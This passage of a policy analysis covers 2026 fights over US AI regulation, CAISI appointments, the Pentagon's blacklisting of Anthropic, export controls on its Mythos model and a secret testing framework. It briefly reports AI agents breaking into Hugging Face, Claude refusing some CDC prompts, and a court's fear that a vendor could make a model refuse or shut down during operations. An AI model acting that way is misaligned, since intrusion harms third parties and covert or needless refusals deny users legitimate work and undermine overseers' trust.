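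- An agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Unlike in his attack on Anthropic a year earlier, he also criticized the terms. He wrote that the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be unaffordable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

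Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 2 percent for one earning $500 million, and 200 percent for a startup earning $5 million. Whether the plan would hurt startups therefore depends on whom it covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier AI, and California and New York already use revenue thresholds that exempt nearly every startup, so a similar threshold may easily answer Sacks's objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of safeguards. A law that covered those models would create the problem Sacks described.

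Much of the other reaction concerned who was speaking. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), The Patriot Post asked who would gain most from the rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Curi reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei in October, before the new outline, to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers of both parties told her that AI executives swung between promising prosperity and predicting doom, which made an already difficult debate harder.

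Amodei's outline for legislation makes it easy for readers who distrust him to respond to him rather than to his proposals. It covers his training as a biologist, his reasons for joining the field and his theory of how Anthropic improves the industry before it presents its five principles.

Some of Amodei's critics want much the same law he does. Karpf complained in September that the industry shouldn't police itself, and Amodei now writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Noah wanted regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't designed. Representative Ro Khanna told Curi that billionaires couldn't be trusted to keep people safe, which is an argument for outside evaluators with legal powers. Steve Bannon and other Trump loyalists had asked for government approval of powerful models before release. They could all support a clause that lets an agency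 block a dangerous model, whatever they think of Amodei.

They have not combined behind such a clause, but distrust of Amodei is only one possible reason. A stronger one is a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote and had been showing to congressional offices, which Politico published in mid-October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Curi reported that it would also have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed.

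These critics mostly shared Anthropic's stated worries and attacked the bill's text. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put Anthropic's existing framework into legislative language and left out ideas too new to draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

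Many readers found it callous that the draft defined an AI catastrophe partly as an incident that kills at least 50 people, but this complaint was weaker than it sounded because California's law already used a similar number. The complaint about state laws was stronger, and a company official soon backed away from parts of the draft. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. He may have intended that all along, but this is the only point in the three cases where suspicion of a powerful company seems to have improved a proposal, and it did so because people compared the company's words with its draft.

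The November outline does well on the first of the five questions because it covers models inside companies, where the danger of AI speeding up its own development would arise. Anthropic voluntarily waits only 14 days, according to Parekh, which is well short of the rule it proposes. Capability thresholds would apply to any company, and Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, which would make it harder for officials to block a model because they dislike its maker. The plan would be hard to carry out, since an agency would need staff who can judge the most advanced models, and companies pay such people far more than governments do. A statute would probably last longer than the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Hearings still need to test the evidence for particular numbers, such as 60 days rather than 30.

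Ordinary political disagreements can help explain why Congress had passed nothing by early December. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found members divided in September, when OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into political intransigence. Many Republicans oppose new regulation on principle. Others think slowing the American industry would give China the lead, an objection to the plan's effects that would remain whoever had proposed it. Companies and states are also fighting over whether federal law should override state law.

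Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, starting in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Amodei's outline isn't a bill yet, so the attacks on him can't have changed its text. Someone still has to define a covered developer, and that definition will determine whether Sacks was right about startups.

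## How fights over people affect agencies, appointments and contracts

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the executive branch made most federal decisions about AI in 2026. Personal quarrels can affect such decisions more easily than they affect statutes. A bill needs a public text and majorities in both chambers, and its opponents usually have months to object. An agency head can cancel a contract or drop a candidate in a day, and may not have to explain why unless somebody sues.

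So few officials run US AI policy that one departure or grudge can change what the government does. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named about half a dozen who were running it "for now", including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. David Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. Bessent was clashing with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the administration's response to AI.

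The executive branch can also correct a mistake faster than Congress. When somebody sues, a court can make officials hand over the documents behind a decision, and those documents are better evidence of motive than anything available for the AI bills.

### Who runs the testing center

The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center tests advanced AI models, so what the government knows about them depends partly on who works there.

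In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, fearing that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST, so the number of objectors is unknown. One source also complained that the department had rushed the hiring. This complaint was stronger because members of Congress from both parties had already criticized NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition.

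Christiano's views were relevant to what the institute would study, since someone who worries about AI escaping human control will probably spend more on testing for it. They were much less relevant to the quality of the tests, which other scientists could check. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's assigned work, such as assessing chemical and biological dangers. But Kaushik also warned that it would be a shame if NIST's best scientists quit over an appointment. An agency can therefore lose expertise whichever side wins such a fight.

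The Commerce Department appointed Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute in April. Its announcement, reproduced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, cited his doctorate from Berkeley, his work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, and the evaluation project he launched, which became METR. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted officials who called the new appointees "the best in their fields", but judging by its headline, the "AI doomer" label spread further. No wave of resignations became public. The episode may have put off other candidates with similar ties, but nobody seems to have studied this.

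Two years later, personal ties apparently did reverse an appointment. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department "decided to move in a different direction". According to the Washington Post, as summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic, and officials asked him to resign. The department didn't say why it had changed its mind, so both accounts could be true.

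The reported objection was to Burns's former employer, not to effective altruism, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been treating the two as nearly the same since February. No CAISI appointment is known to have been blocked or reversed in 2025 or 2026 over effective altruist ties alone.

A director who recently worked for a company that CAISI tests has a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to make the official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about that company. CAISI also tests models from OpenAI, where Burns had worked too, but the Post's account mentioned only Anthropic. If that account is right, the White House objected to Burns's tie to Anthropic more for political reasons than because of a conflict of interest. Political limits on hiring hurt an agency like CAISI, because few people have trained the most advanced models without working for one of the companies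 that make them.

Fall was a well-qualified replacement. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years as a vice president of the research nonprofit MITRE. But he resigned in July, leaving NIST's director to run CAISI temporarily. The public reports don't connect his departure to any quarrel.

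### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of the contract dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

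In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

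A military has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out, but a company can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. Buyers and sellers who disagree like this normally part ways, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But at a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he said, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

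Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth named Amodei in a post that accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind effective altruism. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" around the end of April, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

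The official reasons came after the posts. On March 2, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk that Anthropic posed, and Hegseth formally designated the company the day after. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different job and was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

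### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin's case covered one of the designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract terms.

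Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. She took officials' posts and Michael's complaint about the press as direct evidence that the officials were punishing criticism.

Lin also found that the facts did not meet the law's requirements. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary would sabotage or subvert a national security system, which she took to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. The law required Hegseth to consider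 milder measures first, and Lin found no sign that he had. She ruled for the government on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority was also troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting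 down unexpectedly" during military operations, and it rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's security argument is stronger than the officials' posts suggest. A company that publicly objects to a use has a motive to train its next model to refuse it, and nobody can fully inspect a large model to check whether it has. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude had already refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Lin found no sign of malice and the company worked to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s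 Ruling* that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The argument is weaker against Anthropic in particular, because every supplier's models are opaque and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. A company planning secret sabotage would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. Open refusal is some evidence that a model may turn down certain tasks, but very little evidence that its maker plans sabotage.

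The courts mainly disagreed about what had caused the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the appeals judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted it. Lin thought the cause was Anthropic's publicity. The refusal and the publicity came within the same few weeks, so they are hard to separate, and judges who defer more to the military on security will tend to find the refusal a sufficient explanation.

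On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

### Export controls in June

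Anthropic's next clash with the administration, in June, also mixed a security problem with a personal one. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent on a Thursday to warn that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. On Friday night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. Officials had already threatened such controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing the threat, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

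The security concerns were real enough to justify some response, but the officials who spoke to Axios repeatedly brought up manners. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic and the White House "just speak in different languages" and suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the matter. The article also listed as a provocation that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat", though the expert's politics have no bearing on whether a safeguard works. A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

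### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump set out on his first day back in office to free AI from government constraints, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. By May 2026, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, mainly because of Mythos, which could find security flaws in software unusually quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What the administration did or said | What had just happened |
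|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Ordered every agency to drop Anthropic | Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Late April | Drafted guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's models anyway | Anthropic announced Mythos |
| June 2 | Issued an order on AI security | Concern about Mythos had grown |
| June 12 | Imposed export controls on Anthropic | Amazon reported weak safeguards |
| Early August | Finished a framework for testing models, but didn't publish it | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
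| September 14 | Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" | Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown |
| September 29 | Announced voluntary safety measures by AI companies | Polls showed wide support for regulation |
| October 4 | Trump announced an AI task force | The voluntary measures were five days old |
| November | Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", then opposed "any form of robust regulation" | The midterm campaign ended |

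Trump's description of the danger from AI changed a good deal in two months, but his policy of relying on voluntary agreements seems to have changed much less. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead the task force. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported his remark about guardrails, which included the condition that they not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported on November 19 that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and had rejected robust regulation in the same speech.

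The testing framework is harder to assess because hardly anyone outside the government and a few AI companies has seen it. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, it covers models "with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. It reportedly exempts models that anyone can download, although a day later another report said officials might include them. It also encourages companies to wait until a model is nearly ready for release before showing it to the government. Once they have shown it, their own employees may no longer use it, which would give companies a reason to keep using earlier, less safe versions internally.

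People who usually disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is skeptical of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but saw no good reason to hide how the program works. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the decision a "dangerous mistake". CAISI may also have become less open. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials, including Cairncross, told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments, after it had published more than 40. The Standing is a little-known tracker, so that report needs better confirmation.

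### Persons, events or interests

The White House wanted Mythos despite officials' dislike of Amodei. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that Wiles would meet Amodei on April 17, seven weeks after the ban. By the end of that month, while Hegseth was still insulting Amodei, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a plan to let agencies get around the designation. Events therefore explain the general direction of policy better than personalities do, since each new display of what AI could do led the government to take more control of it.

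Personalities do better at explaining which company was punished. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, officials pressed OpenAI for answers but apparently imposed nothing like the February ban on Anthropic, even though OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company and the case against Anthropic concerned something it might do. However, OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic had not, so an administration that cared only about military access might also have treated them differently. But that wouldn't explain why Trump's order covered civilian agencies. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all stopped using Claude or refused to allow it.

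Economic interests explain Trump's "hoax" remark more easily than events do. He made it days after the loudest warnings of the year, and officials were worried about the stock market and China. His hostility to the people giving the warnings could also explain it. Electoral interests may explain the softer tone that followed, since most Republican voters favored stricter rules and an election was weeks away. Concern for industry and competition with China would explain why testing stayed voluntary.

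Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, who have their own reasons to blame a policy on someone's personal conduct. It also covers less than a year of one administration that governs in an unusually personal way. Court records are better evidence, but they exist only because Anthropic could afford to sue.

### The five questions

The three decisions below raise the same questions of quality as a statute. For Burns, the answers assume that the Post's account was right.

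| Question | Replacing Burns | Penalizing Anthropic | The testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the stated harm? | The department named no harm, and recusal could have handled a conflict of interest | In part: it removes a supplier the Pentagon distrusts, but the ban went far beyond military systems | In part: it provides for tests before release, but reportedly exempts downloadable models |
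| Did its makers weigh the evidence? | Apparently not, if one former job decided it | Lin found the record thin, while the appeals court found it sufficient | Outsiders can't tell |
| Does it apply generally? | No, since Burns's time at OpenAI drew no reported objection | No, it names one company | In principle, but officials can stretch undefined terms |
| Can competent staff carry it out? | Fall was qualified but left within three months | Yes, though the Pentagon allowed up to six months for the switch | Doubtful, with CAISI lacking a permanent director that summer |
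| Does it outlast the people involved? | No | Unclear until the courts finish | Not reliably, since a president can cancel it |

An existing Pentagon policy would have done better on the third question. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI supplier, and OpenAI, xAI and later Google accepted similar terms. If the department had dropped Anthropic under that rule, it would have kept control of its operations without arguing that an American company was a potential saboteur. Critics could still have objected that "any lawful use" is a bad standard for autonomous weapons, but the dispute would have been about the weapons rather than the company.

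Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the White House's control over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Under such a regime, a company's best strategy is to stay on good terms with whoever controls the licensing, and the next administration will inherit the same power. Publishing the framework would let outside experts check whether officials follow it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts they will get the chance. He argues that secrecy will remain the default as long as the White House, rather than Congress, controls AI regulation.
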